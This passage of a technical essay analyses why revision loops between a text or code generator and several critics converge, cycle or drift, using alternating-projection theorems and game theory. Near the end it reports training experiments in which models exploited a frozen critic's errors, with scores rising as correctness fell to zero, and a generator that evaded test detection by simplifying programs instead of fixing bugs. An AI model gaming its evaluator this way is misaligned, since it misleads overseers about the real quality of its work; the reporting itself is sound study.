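Fixed sets are the easiest to arrange. Linters and reliable tests have them, though critics that are language models may not. Small changes to a set do limited damage. Lewis, Luke and Malick (2007) proved in *Local convergence for alternating and averaged nonconvex projections* that if two sets cross cleanly and one then shifts slightly, alternating projections that start from the old common point will reach a new one nearby. The common point moves further when the angle between the sets is smaller. If one of two lines moves sideways by one unit, the crossing moves by 1/sin θ units, which is 1.4 at 45° and 5.8 at 10°. In the 10° leaflet, if the critic asked for 33 words plus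 70% instead of 30 words plus 70%, the only acceptable leaflet would grow from 100 words in each part to 110. An inconsistent critic is therefore a bigger problem when it is nearly opposed to another one. The theorem covers only a single shift, and a critic whose standard moved every round could keep the draft moving indefinitely.

Convexity is a much worse fit. It makes sense for word counts, but no working code lies halfway between a letters-only check and a placeholder. The shop's critics were compatible, so its limit cycle could not have occurred if the sets had been convex and each edit as small as possible.

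The problem can occur even on a number line. One critic accepts only 0 and 10, another accepts only 1 and 10, and each revision moves the draft to the nearest number that the current critic accepts. If the draft starts at 3 and the first critic goes first, it moves to 0, then alternates between 1 and 0, and never reaches 10, which would satisfy both critics. A draft that starts at 6 moves straight to 10, because 10 is closer to 6 than 0 is.

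Lewis and colleagues showed that alternating projections still converge when the sets aren't convex, if the draft starts close enough to a point where the sets cross at a definite angle. The error is then bounded by a shrinking geometric sequence. Their proof required one of the sets to be not too far from convex, but *Transversality and alternating projections for nonconvex sets* (2014) later removed that requirement.

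The convergence guarantee can be limited to drafts that start very close to the common point. The proof by Lewis and colleagues uses a region around that point in which the sets are well behaved. The guarantee covers starting points within (1 − *c*)/4 of that region's radius, where *c* is slightly more than cos θ. That is about 7% of the radius at 45° and 0.4% at 10°. Drafts that start further away may also converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also gives no way to find a suitable start. For a builder, this suggests that a better first draft may do more good than extra rounds.

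Strictly speaking, even this weaker result doesn't apply to text. It requires the sets to still overlap after one of them shifts slightly. Texts are separate points with gaps between them, so a slight shift in either set leaves the two with no point in common.

The gaps can cause trouble in the simplest example, the original leaflet, whose critics require equal parts and exactly 100 words on risks. If the generator has got down to 101 words on benefits and 100 on risks, it can balance the parts by deleting a word on benefits, which would satisfy every critic, or by adding a word on risks. If it always adds, the leaflet goes to 101 and 101, the length critic has it cut back to 101 and 100, and the cycle repeats forever.

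Counting words also changes which edit is smallest. To balance the first draft of 500 and 100, the generator could delete 200 words and write 200 new ones, or it could delete 400. Both options change 400 words, and the deletion reaches the acceptable leaflet at once. The angle between two critics therefore depends on how the builder measures distance, and ordinary edit distance doesn't define an angle. The rate formula helps explain why some pairs of critics are slow, but a builder can't use it to conclude that a particular pair needs 38 rounds.

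Each edit need not be exactly the smallest that satisfies the critic. Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2018) showed in *Inexact alternating projections on nonconvex sets* that revision from a nearby start still converges if each edit misses the nearest acceptable point by a small enough fraction of the distance to it. For two lines that meet at an angle θ, their condition allows a miss of up to 1 − cos θ of the required edit, which is 29% at 45° and 1.5% at 10°.

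Language models tend to change much more code than a repair requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 Python functions, so they knew a minimal repair for each. Nine times out of ten, that repair changed only one or two tokens, the words and symbols that make up code. The leading models' successful repairs changed on average an extra 19.5% of the function, or 13.1% when the prompt asked them to keep as much of the original code as possible. In a function of 100 tokens, that is roughly 20 or 13 unnecessary changes on top of the one or two necessary ones. Training can make this worse. In the experiments reported in *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct repairs made larger and larger edits.

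An edit this large can still satisfy the critic who asked for it. But the new draft could be anywhere in that critic's acceptance set, and it could be further than the old draft was from every draft that the other critics accept. In that case, the argument that the distance never grows no longer applies.

### What a builder can measure

There is no practical test for whether a critic's acceptance set is convex. The other two conditions are easier to check. A builder can submit the same draft several times and compare the verdicts to see whether a critic's standard is fixed. The builder can check whether an edit was larger than necessary by undoing one piece at a time and running the critic again. Any piece whose removal leaves the verdict unchanged wasn't needed for that critic. Rerunning the critic takes little compute when it is a linter or a set of tests, and much more when it is a language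 model.

The size of each edit is the easiest thing to record. In the projection model with two lines, the edits made for any one critic shrink by the same factor, cos²θ, every round, so a builder can estimate the factor from the log without knowing the angle. If each round's edit is half the size of the last, a few more rounds should be enough. At 97%, the loop will need about 150 rounds to reduce the error to a hundredth of its current size.

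Edits by real models can follow this kind of curve. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 improve the same abstracts repeatedly, the average size of its edits fell roughly exponentially, by about the same proportion each round. But that loop had no separate critics, so the pattern isn't evidence that the model was projecting onto anyone's acceptance set. Edits can also shrink when revision has stalled with objections unresolved, so the builder has to check the blocking findings as well as the size of the edits.

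If no draft satisfies every critic, the edits generally stop shrinking before they reach zero. But over four or five rounds, edits that shrink by 3% a round look almost the same as edits that have stopped shrinking, and random variation in a model's output could easily hide the difference.

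## Critics that no draft can satisfy

Suppose a style critic accepts a function only if it has at most 40 lines, while a security critic requires so many checks that the function needs at least 50. The first draft has 46 lines. The generator cuts six lines for the style critic, adds ten for the security critic, and keeps alternating between 40 and 50 until someone stops it. No draft can satisfy both critics, so the loop fails even under ideal conditions for alternating projections, where both acceptance sets are convex and fixed and every edit is as small as possible.

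If the critics were compatible, the edits would shrink towards zero, but here they stay at ten lines, the gap between the two standards.

### The gap between two critics

The gap has this meaning for any two critics with convex acceptance sets, however many numbers it takes to describe a draft. Censor and Zaknoon recount Cheney and Goldstein's 1959 proof that alternating projections can settle only on a closest pair of points, one from each set. If such a pair exists and a draft can be described by finitely many numbers, the loop always approaches one.

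If the loop alternates between *a*, which the first critic accepts, and *b*, which the second accepts, then no edit between the two critics' sets is shorter than the one from *a* to *b*. This follows from the same right angle that made compatible critics converge. Two parallel lines can be drawn through *a* and *b*, at right angles to the edit between them. Since *a* is the nearest point to *b* that the first critic accepts, that critic's whole set lies on or beyond the line through *a*. Likewise, the second critic's set lies on or beyond the line through *b*. Any edit from one set to the other must cross the strip between the lines, and the edit from *a* to *b* crosses it by the shortest route.

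In the example of the leaflet on benefits and risks, one critic allows at most 200 words in total, and the other requires at least 120 on each part. The first draft has 300 words on benefits and 100 on risks.

| Round | After the critic of the total | After the critic of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 and 0 | 200 and 120 |
| 2 | 140 and 60 | 140 and 120 |
| 3 | 110 and 90 | 120 and 120 |
| 4 | 100 and 100 | 120 and 120 |

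Every later round repeats round 4. The two requirements differ by 20 words per part, so the builder could end the conflict by raising the total limit to 240 words or lowering the minimum for each part to 100. The builder can work out the size of the disagreement from the cycle, but not which critic's requirement should change.

The first draft doesn't affect the gap. Borwein and Tam (2018), in *The Cyclic Douglas-Rachford Method for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems*, cite a theorem that the change from each draft in the cycle to the next is the same whichever draft the loop starts from. The drafts themselves can still differ because, for example, if neither critic cares how many comments the function has, the smallest edits will leave that number as it was in the first draft.

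According to the same theorem, a loop between convex sets that doesn't approach a cycle must run off to infinity. Suppose that on a graph, one critic accepts everything on or below the horizontal axis, and the other accepts everything on or above the curve *y* = 1/*x*, for positive *x*. The curve approaches the axis without touching it, so no closest pair of points exists. Each round moves the draft slightly further to the right. A draft that starts at *x* = 1 will be at about *x* = 14 after 10,000 rounds. The edits shrink towards zero, as they would with compatible critics, even though no draft satisfies both.

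The critics produce this drift by themselves. A critic that enforces a maximum length prevents it, because one bounded set is enough to guarantee a cycle, as Gubin, Polyak and Raik proved in 1967 for any number of critics.

### Three critics in turn

The cycle is harder to interpret with three critics. Suppose a leaflet must fill exactly 300 words and may cover only benefits, risks and dosage. One critic rejects any text on benefits because it looks like advertising, another rejects any text on risks because doctors should explain those, and a third rejects any text on dosage because the box already gives it. Any two would accept a leaflet entirely about the subject neither of them rejects. No leaflet can satisfy all three, because it would have to fill 300 words without covering any of the permitted subjects.

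The possible leaflets form an equilateral triangle, with a leaflet about a single subject at each corner. Each side is one critic's acceptance set, the leaflets that leave out one subject. The smallest edit that removes a subject divides its words equally between the other two.

The table follows a leaflet that starts with 100 words each on benefits, risks and dosage. The numbers are word counts, in that order.

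| Stage | Round 1 | Limit cycle |
|---|---|---|
| After the benefits critic | 0, 150, 150 | 0, 200, 100 |
| After the risks critic | 75, 0, 225 | 100, 0, 200 |
| After the dosage critic | 187.5, 112.5, 0 | 200, 100, 0 |

Each further round cuts the distance to the cycle to an eighth of what it was. On the triangle, the drafts settle into a cycle through the points one third of the way along each side. At every stage of the cycle, the leaflet gives the most space to the subject that the next critic will remove.

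If the critics take their turns in the opposite order, the cycle is mirrored, and the leaflet has 100 words on risks and 200 on dosage after the benefits critic's turn, instead of 200 and 100. A builder who runs the benefits critic last and stops after a full round will therefore publish twice as many words about risks in the original order as in the reverse. Few builders would think of the critics' order as a decision about what the leaflet says.

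With two critics, the order matters less. The draft alternates between 40 and 50 lines whichever critic goes first, although the final version still satisfies whichever critic came last before the loop stopped.

### A cycle that optimises nothing

The cycle does not minimize the amount of editing, even though every edit is as small as possible. It moves 200 words at each step, while a loop around the midpoints of the sides, where two subjects have 150 words each, would move only 150.

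The loop doesn't stay at the midpoints because each edit takes account only of the draft before it. If that draft has 150 words on benefits and 150 on risks, the nearest leaflet without benefits has 225 words on risks and 75 on dosage. The risks critic then has to remove 225 words instead of 150.

In *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011) settled a question open since the 1960s. They proved that for three or more closed convex sets, in two or more dimensions, no single function has the limit cycles as its minimisers for every choice of the sets.

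The proof for three critics starts by supposing that such a function, Φ(*p*, *q*, *r*), exists, where *p*, *q* and *r* are the drafts that the first, second and third critics accept. The critics take turns in the order third, second, first, so *r* is the draft nearest to *p* that the third critic accepts, *q* is the draft nearest to *r* that the second accepts, and *p* is the draft nearest to *q* that the first accepts.

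1. Let the first critic accept only the point 0 and the second only some point *z*. Whatever convex set the third critic accepts, its draft is the point of that set nearest to 0. For Φ to pick this point every time, Φ(0, *z*, *r*) can depend only on how far *r* is from 0, and not on its direction. (There can be exceptions at isolated distances, which the proof avoids.)
2. Now let the second critic accept the whole segment from −*z* to *z*, and the third only a point *w*, which lies beyond *z* in the same direction. The second critic's draft is *z*, the end nearer to *w*, so Φ(0, *z*, *w*) must be less than Φ(0, −*z*, *w*).
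3. If the third critic accepts only −*w* instead, the second critic's draft is −*z*, so Φ(0, −*z*, −*w*) must be less than Φ(0, *z*, −*w*).
4. But *w* and −*w* are equally far from 0, so by step 1, replacing one with the other changes nothing. Step 3 then makes Φ(0, −*z*, *w*) less than Φ(0, *z*, *w*), which contradicts step 2.

Two critics avoid this because both are reducing the same distance, the one between their drafts. With three critics, each one moves its draft closer to the previous critic's, which may increase the distance between its draft and the next critic's.

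The theorem rules out a general function, though not one made to fit a particular set of critics. A builder whose drafts cycle among three critics therefore has no reason to treat any of those drafts as a good compromise. The builder also can't measure the size of the conflict from the edits, which is possible with two critics.

### Averaging the edits

A builder can get a compromise by having the generator work out the smallest edit that would satisfy each critic, starting from the same draft each time, and then move to the average of the results, instead of taking the critics in turn. The builder can give some critics more weight than others. Censor and Zaknoon describe a 1994 result by Combettes, which shows that if at least one of the convex sets is bounded, the drafts approach a point that minimises the weighted sum of the squared distances to all the sets.

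For the style and security critics, the compromise is 45 lines, five away from each standard. If security gets three quarters of the weight, the compromise is 47.5 lines. For the triangle, the compromise is the centre, with 100 words on each subject, and the order of the critics no longer matters.

But neither critic accepts 45 lines, and all three leaflet critics reject the centre. The leaflet also began at the centre, so a loop that averages the edits would never change the first draft. A leaflet about benefits alone would satisfy two of the three critics, but the method does not produce it because squaring the distances gives one large violation more weight than several small ones.

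Nearly meeting a standard is useful for some standards but may be useless for others. A function five lines over the style limit is almost as readable as one within it, but a function five lines short of the security minimum may lack the check that would have stopped an attack.

Two variants keep the final draft acceptable to at least one critic. In the first, which Combettes and Bondon studied in 1999, some requirements are hard and the rest are soft. The goal is a draft that meets all the hard requirements and violates the soft ones as little as possible. If the security requirement is hard, the answer is 50 lines. If only the dosage critic's requirement is hard, the leaflet gets 150 words on benefits and 150 on risks.

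The second variant, from the 2011 paper by Baillon and colleagues, keeps a separate draft for each critic. Each round, every critic's draft moves to the acceptable point nearest to the average of the other critics' drafts. If at least one critic's set of acceptable drafts is bounded, the drafts approach a group that minimises the sum of the squared distances between all pairs. In the triangle, these are the three midpoints. A person could choose between three finished leaflets, each acceptable to a different critic, but the generator has to maintain three drafts.

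### Taking smaller steps

The generator can also keep revising for each critic in turn but make only part of each edit, which mathematicians call *under-relaxation*. With half steps, if the style critic's edit would cut six lines from a 46-line function, the generator cuts three. The function's length then settles into a narrower cycle than the one between 40 and 50 lines that full edits produce.

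| Share of each edit made | Limit cycle, in lines | Rounds to cut the distance from the cycle to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 and 50 | 1 |
| Half | 43.3 and 46.7 | 4 |
| A tenth | 44.7 and 45.3 | 22 |
| A hundredth | 44.97 and 45.03 | 230 |

If the generator makes a share ε of each edit, the gap is 10ε/(2 − ε) lines, so smaller steps bring the cycle closer to 45 lines, the same compromise that averaging gives. In the triangle, half steps leave about 67 words on the subject the last critic objected to, 133 on the subject the next critic will object to, and 100 on the third. With smaller steps, all three approach 100.

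This happens because a draft that barely moves between critics looks almost the same to each of them. *Asymptotic behavior of compositions of under-relaxed nonexpansive operators* (Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti, 2013) showed that one round of small steps, scaled by a factor ε, has nearly the same effect as one step of averaging. The difference is proportional to ε², so it shrinks faster than the steps do.

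De Pierro conjectured in 2001 that, as ε goes to zero, the limit cycles reached from a given first draft always shrink to a single point that minimises the sum of the squared distances. Baillon and colleagues proved this for two convex sets, provided that a draft can be described by finitely many numbers and a minimiser exists. They also proved it for any number of sets if one of them is bounded and there is only one minimiser, as in the triangle.

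*A Counterexample to De Pierro's Conjecture* (Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson, 2018) shows that the conjecture is false in general, using three bounded convex sets in three-dimensional space. Two of them are vertical line segments. The third is a solid with a path along its surface that zigzags between top and bottom infinitely often, in ever narrower facets. The best compromises form a vertical segment. As the steps get smaller, the cycle shrinks and approaches this segment, but it also follows the zigzag up and down and never settles at one height.

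In this example, the step size determines which compromise the loop reaches. The first draft has no influence, because each step size has only one cycle. Only a very unusual shape produces this behaviour, and even here small steps bring the loop close to one of the best compromises. A builder with several equally good compromises should still choose between them deliberately, because the step size is an arbitrary basis for the choice.

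The generator can also start with large steps and reduce them over time. Suppose it makes all of the first edit, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on. Each draft's length is then the average of all the lengths the critics have asked for so far, which gives 40, 45, 43.3, 45, 44, 45 and so on, approaching 45. Censor and Zaknoon describe a 2004 theorem they proved with De Pierro that covers this kind of schedule. If the drafts stay within bounds, the sum of squared distances approaches its minimum whether or not the critics are compatible. The steps have to shrink to zero gradually, and their sum has to be infinite. If they shrink too fast, the drafts can stop changing before they reach the compromise.

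Small steps also make edit size a less reliable sign of convergence. When the generator applies a tenth of each edit, the function eventually changes by only about half a line at a time, but both critics still block it.

### Cycles in real loops

All these results require convex acceptance sets, but the acceptance sets for code are rarely convex. Without convexity, the loop can get stuck even when the critics are compatible, as happened on the number line with the two critics that both accepted 10. The steady edits then make the critics look incompatible when they are not.

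*Quantitative convergence analysis of iterated expansive, set-valued mappings* (2016) contains an example of the same kind. The same sets have two cycles, one with a gap and one without, and which one the loop reaches depends on the starting point. A cycle that returns when the builder starts from a very different first draft is therefore better evidence of a conflict than a single cycle, though not proof.

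The repeated texts that Jiang and colleagues found in failed runs weren't signs of conflicting requirements either. Each task with requirements on particular words or on sentences came with a human-written answer that met all of them, yet 79% of the failed runs on the word tasks and 90% on the sentence tasks contained a repeat. Most often the model got stuck on a single text, and only about 8% or 9% of the failures ended in a cycle of two to four texts.

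A model can also write working code and then break it when the tests don't conflict. In *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) had models revise programs for problems such as planning delivery routes. After each revision, the system ran the program on several test cases and reported the failures. Revisions often broke cases that had worked before. One program passed all five cases, which showed that they were compatible, but a later version passed none.

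Cao and colleagues then limited how much the model could change. When few cases passed, the instructions allowed it to replace the whole algorithm. As more passed, they allowed only local changes, and once all of them passed, only harmless adjustments to numbers. This limit alone raised the share of runs that converged from 55.2% to 91.4%. A measure of how well working programs survived later revisions rose from 40.0% to 92.3%.

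Always making small edits didn't help. In a separate comparison, the adaptive limit scored 72.8% on a combined measure of quality and correctness, against 69.1% for always making broad edits and 65.4% for always making small ones. A program with the wrong algorithm needs a large change before small ones can help. The adaptive limit resembles the schedule of shrinking steps, but the small edits here were complete repairs rather than partial ones. The experiment therefore supports careful editing when the critics are compatible, but has little bearing on whether small steps produce a good compromise when they aren't.

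Models also distort the gap when the conflict is real, because they don't make exactly the edit a critic asks for. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B could delete too much when asked to shorten a text and add too little when asked to lengthen it. If a generator makes every edit a fifth too large, the draft that alternated between 40 and 50 lines will alternate between 37.5 and 52.5, and the gap will grow from 10 lines to 15. If it makes only half of each edit, the gap will shrink to 3.3 lines.

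If the log contains a draft that the first critic accepted and another that the second accepted, the two acceptance sets are no further apart than those two drafts, even if the edits are inexact and the sets aren't convex. The sets may be much closer, or overlap.

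## What game theory says about repeated revision

The mathematics of projections requires a measure of how far apart two drafts are, and code rarely has a good one. Game theory requires only a list of which changes each participant would count as an improvement, so it also covers drafts that differ in yes-or-no ways, such as whether a function uses a placeholder. However, it doesn't measure how large a conflict is.

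In a *game*, each player has a set of choices and a payoff that depends on what everyone chooses. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

### Who the players are

A player in a game has to choose something. A linter is a critic but not a player, because it applies the same rules whatever the generator does.

When the critics are fixed, the generator is the only player and the critics' standards determine its payoff, so the game is an ordinary optimisation problem.

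Critics become players in the game theory sense when each controls part of the draft. For example, one critic might choose the topic of a leaflet's headline and another the topic of its opening sentence, while the generator only writes what they ask for. Each critic's verdict then depends on the other's choice.

A critic can also adapt, for example by learning which mistakes a particular generator tends to make, and then the generator and the critic are both players. This happens mainly in training, where researchers adjust the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A cycle in training means the generator returns to an old way of writing, not to an old draft. When the critics are fixed, or each controls part of the draft, only the draft changes.

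### The graph of improving moves

Repeated revision can be represented as a graph in which each possible draft is a dot, and an arrow runs from one dot to another if the player who makes that change would consider it an improvement. A revision process that makes only improving changes follows the arrows, so it can cycle only if some of them form a closed circuit.

The critics of the shop's function are fixed. Suppose the generator gives a draft 4 penalty points if the security critic blocks it, 2 if the tests do and 1 if the linter does, and makes only changes that lower the total. The four drafts score 7, 2, 1 and 0, so an arrow leads from each draft to the next.

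Under this scoring, the shop's limit cycle between the letters-only check and the doubled apostrophes can't occur. The letters-only version scores 2 and the doubled-apostrophe version scores 4, so the only arrow between them points to the letters-only version. The generator in that example cycled because it responded only to the latest objection, in effect using the security critic's ranking in one round and the tests' ranking in the next.

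The weights matter because if the generator only counted blocking findings, drafts 2 and 3 would have one each and no arrow would join them. A generator that couldn't jump straight from draft 2 to draft 4 would then be stuck at draft 2.

The penalty total with its sign reversed is a *potential function*, a single number that rises with every revision, so no draft can recur. With finitely many drafts, the loop must eventually stop. A builder can ensure that such a function exists by testing each revision before accepting it, as the next section explains. A majority vote among critics may not provide one, because majorities can prefer draft A to B, B to C and C to A.

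### Games with a potential function

When critics control different parts of a draft, each improving move changes only one critic's part and raises that critic's payoff. A potential function, a single number that rises with every improving move, may still exist. Suppose one critic controls a leaflet's headline and another controls its opening sentence. Each part can be about benefits or risks, and both critics require the two parts to match. A function that equals 1 when they match and 0 when they don't is a potential function, because every improving move turns a mismatch into a match.

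Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition in 1996. A game has an *exact potential* if some function P of everyone's choices changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes a choice. It has an *ordinal potential* if the two changes always have the same sign. With finitely many drafts, either kind rules out cycles of improving moves, by the argument used for the penalty points. The loop stops at a Nash equilibrium, because anywhere else some player still has an improving move.

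The reverse also holds, in a slightly weaker form. If the arrows never form a circuit, we can label each draft with the length of the longest chain of arrows that starts there. Every improving move lowers this label, so the label's negative rises. A revision process made up of improving moves therefore cannot cycle exactly when there is some number that rises with every such move, even if nobody has written it down.

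Exact potentials arise when the critics agree about how their parts should fit together. For example, a headline critic might give up to 3 points for a clear headline, and an opening critic up to 3 for a clear opening. Both add 2 points if the headline and opening have the same subject. The potential is the sum of the two clarity scores, plus 2 if the subjects match. A new headline changes the headline critic's score and the potential by the same amount, and a new opening does the same for the opening critic's score and the potential. This suggests giving critics a common test for anything that depends on both their parts.

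A potential function doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose both critics give 2 points to a leaflet that leads with risks throughout, 1 point to one that leads with benefits throughout, and none to a mixture. If the leaflet already leads with benefits throughout, neither critic gains by changing only its own part, so the loop stops there even though both critics would score the other version higher. The repair in Contrast Security's run was similarly difficult because two parts of the program had to change together.

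The players must also move one at a time. Suppose the headline is about benefits and the opening is about risks, and the generator carries out both critics' requests at once. The headline switches to risks while the opening switches to benefits, and the next round switches them back. This cycle continues forever even though the game has a potential function and two acceptable drafts. Builders who run critics in parallel should therefore check how the requests combine before applying them all to the same draft.

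*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) cites a 2017 proof that when players learn simultaneously, a standard learning rule can behave chaotically even in potential games with two players and two choices each.

### A cycle of four drafts

In another version of this example, the opening critic requires the opening to be about a different subject from the headline, to avoid repetition. The headline critic still requires the two to match.

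| Draft | Headline | Opening | Who objects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benefits | Benefits | Repetition critic | Opening becomes risks |
| 2 | Benefits | Risks | Matching critic | Headline becomes risks |
| 3 | Risks | Risks | Repetition critic | Opening becomes benefits |
| 4 | Risks | Benefits | Matching critic | Headline becomes benefits |

The fourth change brings back draft 1. Each change fully satisfies the critic that makes it, yet the loop never ends. No potential function can exist, because it would have to rise with each of the four changes and still return to its starting value at draft 1. Game theorists call this game Matching Pennies.

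Monderer and Shapley also found a test for exact potentials. Suppose two players take turns changing their choices and then changing them back, which makes a circuit of four steps. An exact potential exists if and only if the mover's gains and losses sum to zero over every such circuit. Here the mover gains 1 point at each step, so the sum is 4. A builder whose critics give numerical scores could run this test on any two features of a draft, and the critics would have only four versions to judge. A nonzero sum doesn't prove that the loop will cycle, since an ordinal potential may still exist.

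In the shop example, a chance revision could end the cycle. It can't here, because no leaflet satisfies both critics.

The game has an equilibrium only if the critics can choose at random. If each picks its subject by tossing a fair coin, neither can raise its chance of being satisfied above one half by choosing differently. This is of little use for a single leaflet, because one of the critics will still reject it.

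### A critic that adapts

The simplest model of an adapting critic uses two numbers. Let *x* be the error in the draft's length, positive if the text is too long and negative if it is too short. Let *y* be the critic's pressure, positive if it presses for cuts and negative if it presses for additions. The critic's payoff is *xy* and the generator's is −*xy*, so the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player gains whatever the other loses. Its only equilibrium is *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, where the text is the right length and the critic isn't pressing for any change.

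Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this game to explain why the two networks used to train an image generator often oscillate instead of settling. One network is trained to produce images that fool the other, which is trained to tell them from real ones.

Suppose both players adjust at the same moment by a step of size η, each in the direction that improves its own payoff:

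new *x* = *x* − η*y*

new *y* = *y* + η*x*

Squaring and adding the new values gives

(*x* − η*y*)² + (*y* + η*x*)² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²),

because the two terms in *xy* cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance is 1.64 times as large after 100 steps.

If the text starts out too long, the critic's pressure for cuts grows as the generator cuts. The pressure peaks when the text reaches the right length, so the generator keeps cutting and the text becomes too short. The critic then slowly reverses, and the same thing happens in the other direction. A full turn takes about 63 steps and leaves the players 37% further from equilibrium. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01, a turn takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by 3%.

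The order of the steps matters more than their size. If the generator moves first and the critic then responds to the new fault instead of the old one, the quantity *x*² + *y*² − η*xy* stays constant. This keeps the players on a closed curve around the equilibrium, neither converging to it nor diverging from it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the general condition for this, which any step smaller than 2 satisfies in the *xy* game. It also notes that people who train image generators mostly use alternating steps, although much of the theory is about simultaneous ones.

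With alternating steps, the average of all the faults so far converges to zero. Each step changes the pressure by η times the new fault, so the faults add up to the total change in pressure divided by η. Because the pressure stays within a fixed range, the upper bound on the average fault is inversely proportional to the number of steps. Starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 with η = 0.1, the bound is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 1,000. Gidel and colleagues proved that averaging fails with simultaneous steps, because the swings grow too fast for averaging to cancel them.

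Averaging is useful in training, where one can average the weights of successive versions of a model, but it doesn't help with drafts because a reader gets only one of them. If a text is 50 words too long in one round and 50 words too short in the next, its average length is right, but both drafts are the wrong length.

Each player can also respond to where its opponent is heading. In an *optimistic* update, the generator estimates the next pressure by adding the latest change in pressure to the current pressure, and reacts to that estimate. The critic treats the fault in the same way. A related method, *extrapolation*, computes a trial step for both players, then uses the payoffs at the trial point to take the real step. In the *xy* game this changes the generator's step to *x* − η*y* − η²*x*. The last term pulls *x* slightly towards zero, which is enough to turn the outward spiral inward.

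| Update, with η = 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | Spirals outwards |
| Alternating | Between 0.98 and 1.03 | Circles |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | Spirals inwards |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 | Spirals inwards |

A penalty on extreme choices can have a similar effect. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) combines averaging with a penalty that gives its game a single equilibrium, and proves that the averaged versions of its models can't oscillate. The proof requires payoffs with a convenient shape, which large networks usually don't have.

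### Learning that returns to where it started

The circling in the *xy* game is not peculiar to that game. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that it occurs throughout a large class of zero-sum games, under these conditions:

- There are two players, each with finitely many choices, and one gains what the other loses.
- The game has an equilibrium in which both players use every one of their choices with some probability.
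- Each player learns by "following the regularised leader". It keeps a running total of what each choice would have earned and favours the leaders, while a penalty keeps it from committing entirely to one choice.
- Time is continuous, so the players adjust constantly by infinitely small amounts.

Under these conditions, from almost every starting point, the players' probabilities return infinitely often to within any given distance of where they began, however small. Mathematicians call this *recurrence*. It is weaker than a limit cycle because the probabilities needn't return to exactly the same point or at regular intervals.

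The proof rests on two facts about the differences between the running totals. First, the learning process moves any region of starting points without changing its volume, so the region can't shrink to a single point as it would if everything converged. Second, a certain quantity stays constant, which keeps the differences from growing without limit. In the *xy* game with infinitely small steps, the corresponding quantity is *x*² + *y*². Poincaré proved in 1890 that motion which preserves volume and stays within bounds must keep coming back.

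Matching Pennies meets the condition on the equilibrium, since each player uses each choice half the time. If the two leaflet critics learned their probabilities in this way, the probabilities would circle around one half and never settle there.

Players gradually abandon choices that are useless in equilibrium and may keep circling among the rest. They converge only when the game has a single equilibrium in which each player makes one definite choice. The recurrence theorem also applies to networks of players in which each pair plays a zero-sum game, as long as the equilibrium condition still holds.

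Players can circle like this while learning very well by the usual standard, *regret*, which is the average amount by which a player's best single choice in hindsight would have beaten what it did. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that each player's regret falls in inverse proportion to time. Two learning models can therefore have good average scores without having settled down.

Real training uses steps of finite size. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria* explains that with such steps, the quantity that had been constant slowly grows, so play moves away from the equilibrium, as it did with simultaneous steps in the *xy* game.

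### Training a critic and a generator together

Adapting critics can cause endless cycling, but keeping the critic fixed during training can cause drift instead. In the *xy* game, a generator facing a constant pressure of 1 would cut the text by the same amount at every step and never stop.

Something like this happens to real models. In one experiment in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a model trained against a frozen critic improved at first, then learned to exploit the critic's errors. Over the next 1,250 or so updates, the critic's score for the model's answers rose from about 3 to over 80, while the share of correct answers fell from 78% to zero. Using a better frozen critic didn't prevent this.

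*RLAC* (2025) describes a milder case. Its generator writes programs, and its critic proposes a test that the program might fail. An outside check determines whether the program fails, and the critic gets the point if it does and the generator if it doesn't. When only the generator learned, the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. The generator had partly learned to avoid detection by writing simpler programs instead of fixing the bugs. When the critic learned too, the share stayed above 39%.

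There is good reason to let critics adapt, but whether this leads to cycling in practice seems to depend on the critic's reward. Some groups have given the critic the opposite aim from the generator's. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them. The test model also earned points for valid tests, so the game wasn't purely zero-sum. On HumanEval+, a standard set of programming problems, the smallest code model's score rose from 63.4 to 72.7, a slightly larger gain than from training on human-written tests. Over time, the numbers of newly discovered and repaired failures approached a balance.

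This looks like progress towards an equilibrium, but it depended partly on a record of tests that the code model had failed, which the system reused later. Without the record, the score was 69.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting, saying that the code model reintroduced old bugs while it learned to pass the latest tests. That would be a form of cycling. The explanation is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it, and the model did slightly better without the record on one of the other two benchmarks. The record also drops a test once the code passes it, so it can't catch a bug that returns later.

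Other systems take similar precautions. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) calls cycling and forgetting common failures of adversarial training. It trains its critic on a mixture of old and new answers and pauses that training whenever the critic is accurate enough. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, also replay old answers. Their first critic labelled single answers as written by an expert or by the model. As the model approached expert quality, this critic could only guess, and training became unstable. They replaced it with a critic that compares two answers and can declare a tie.

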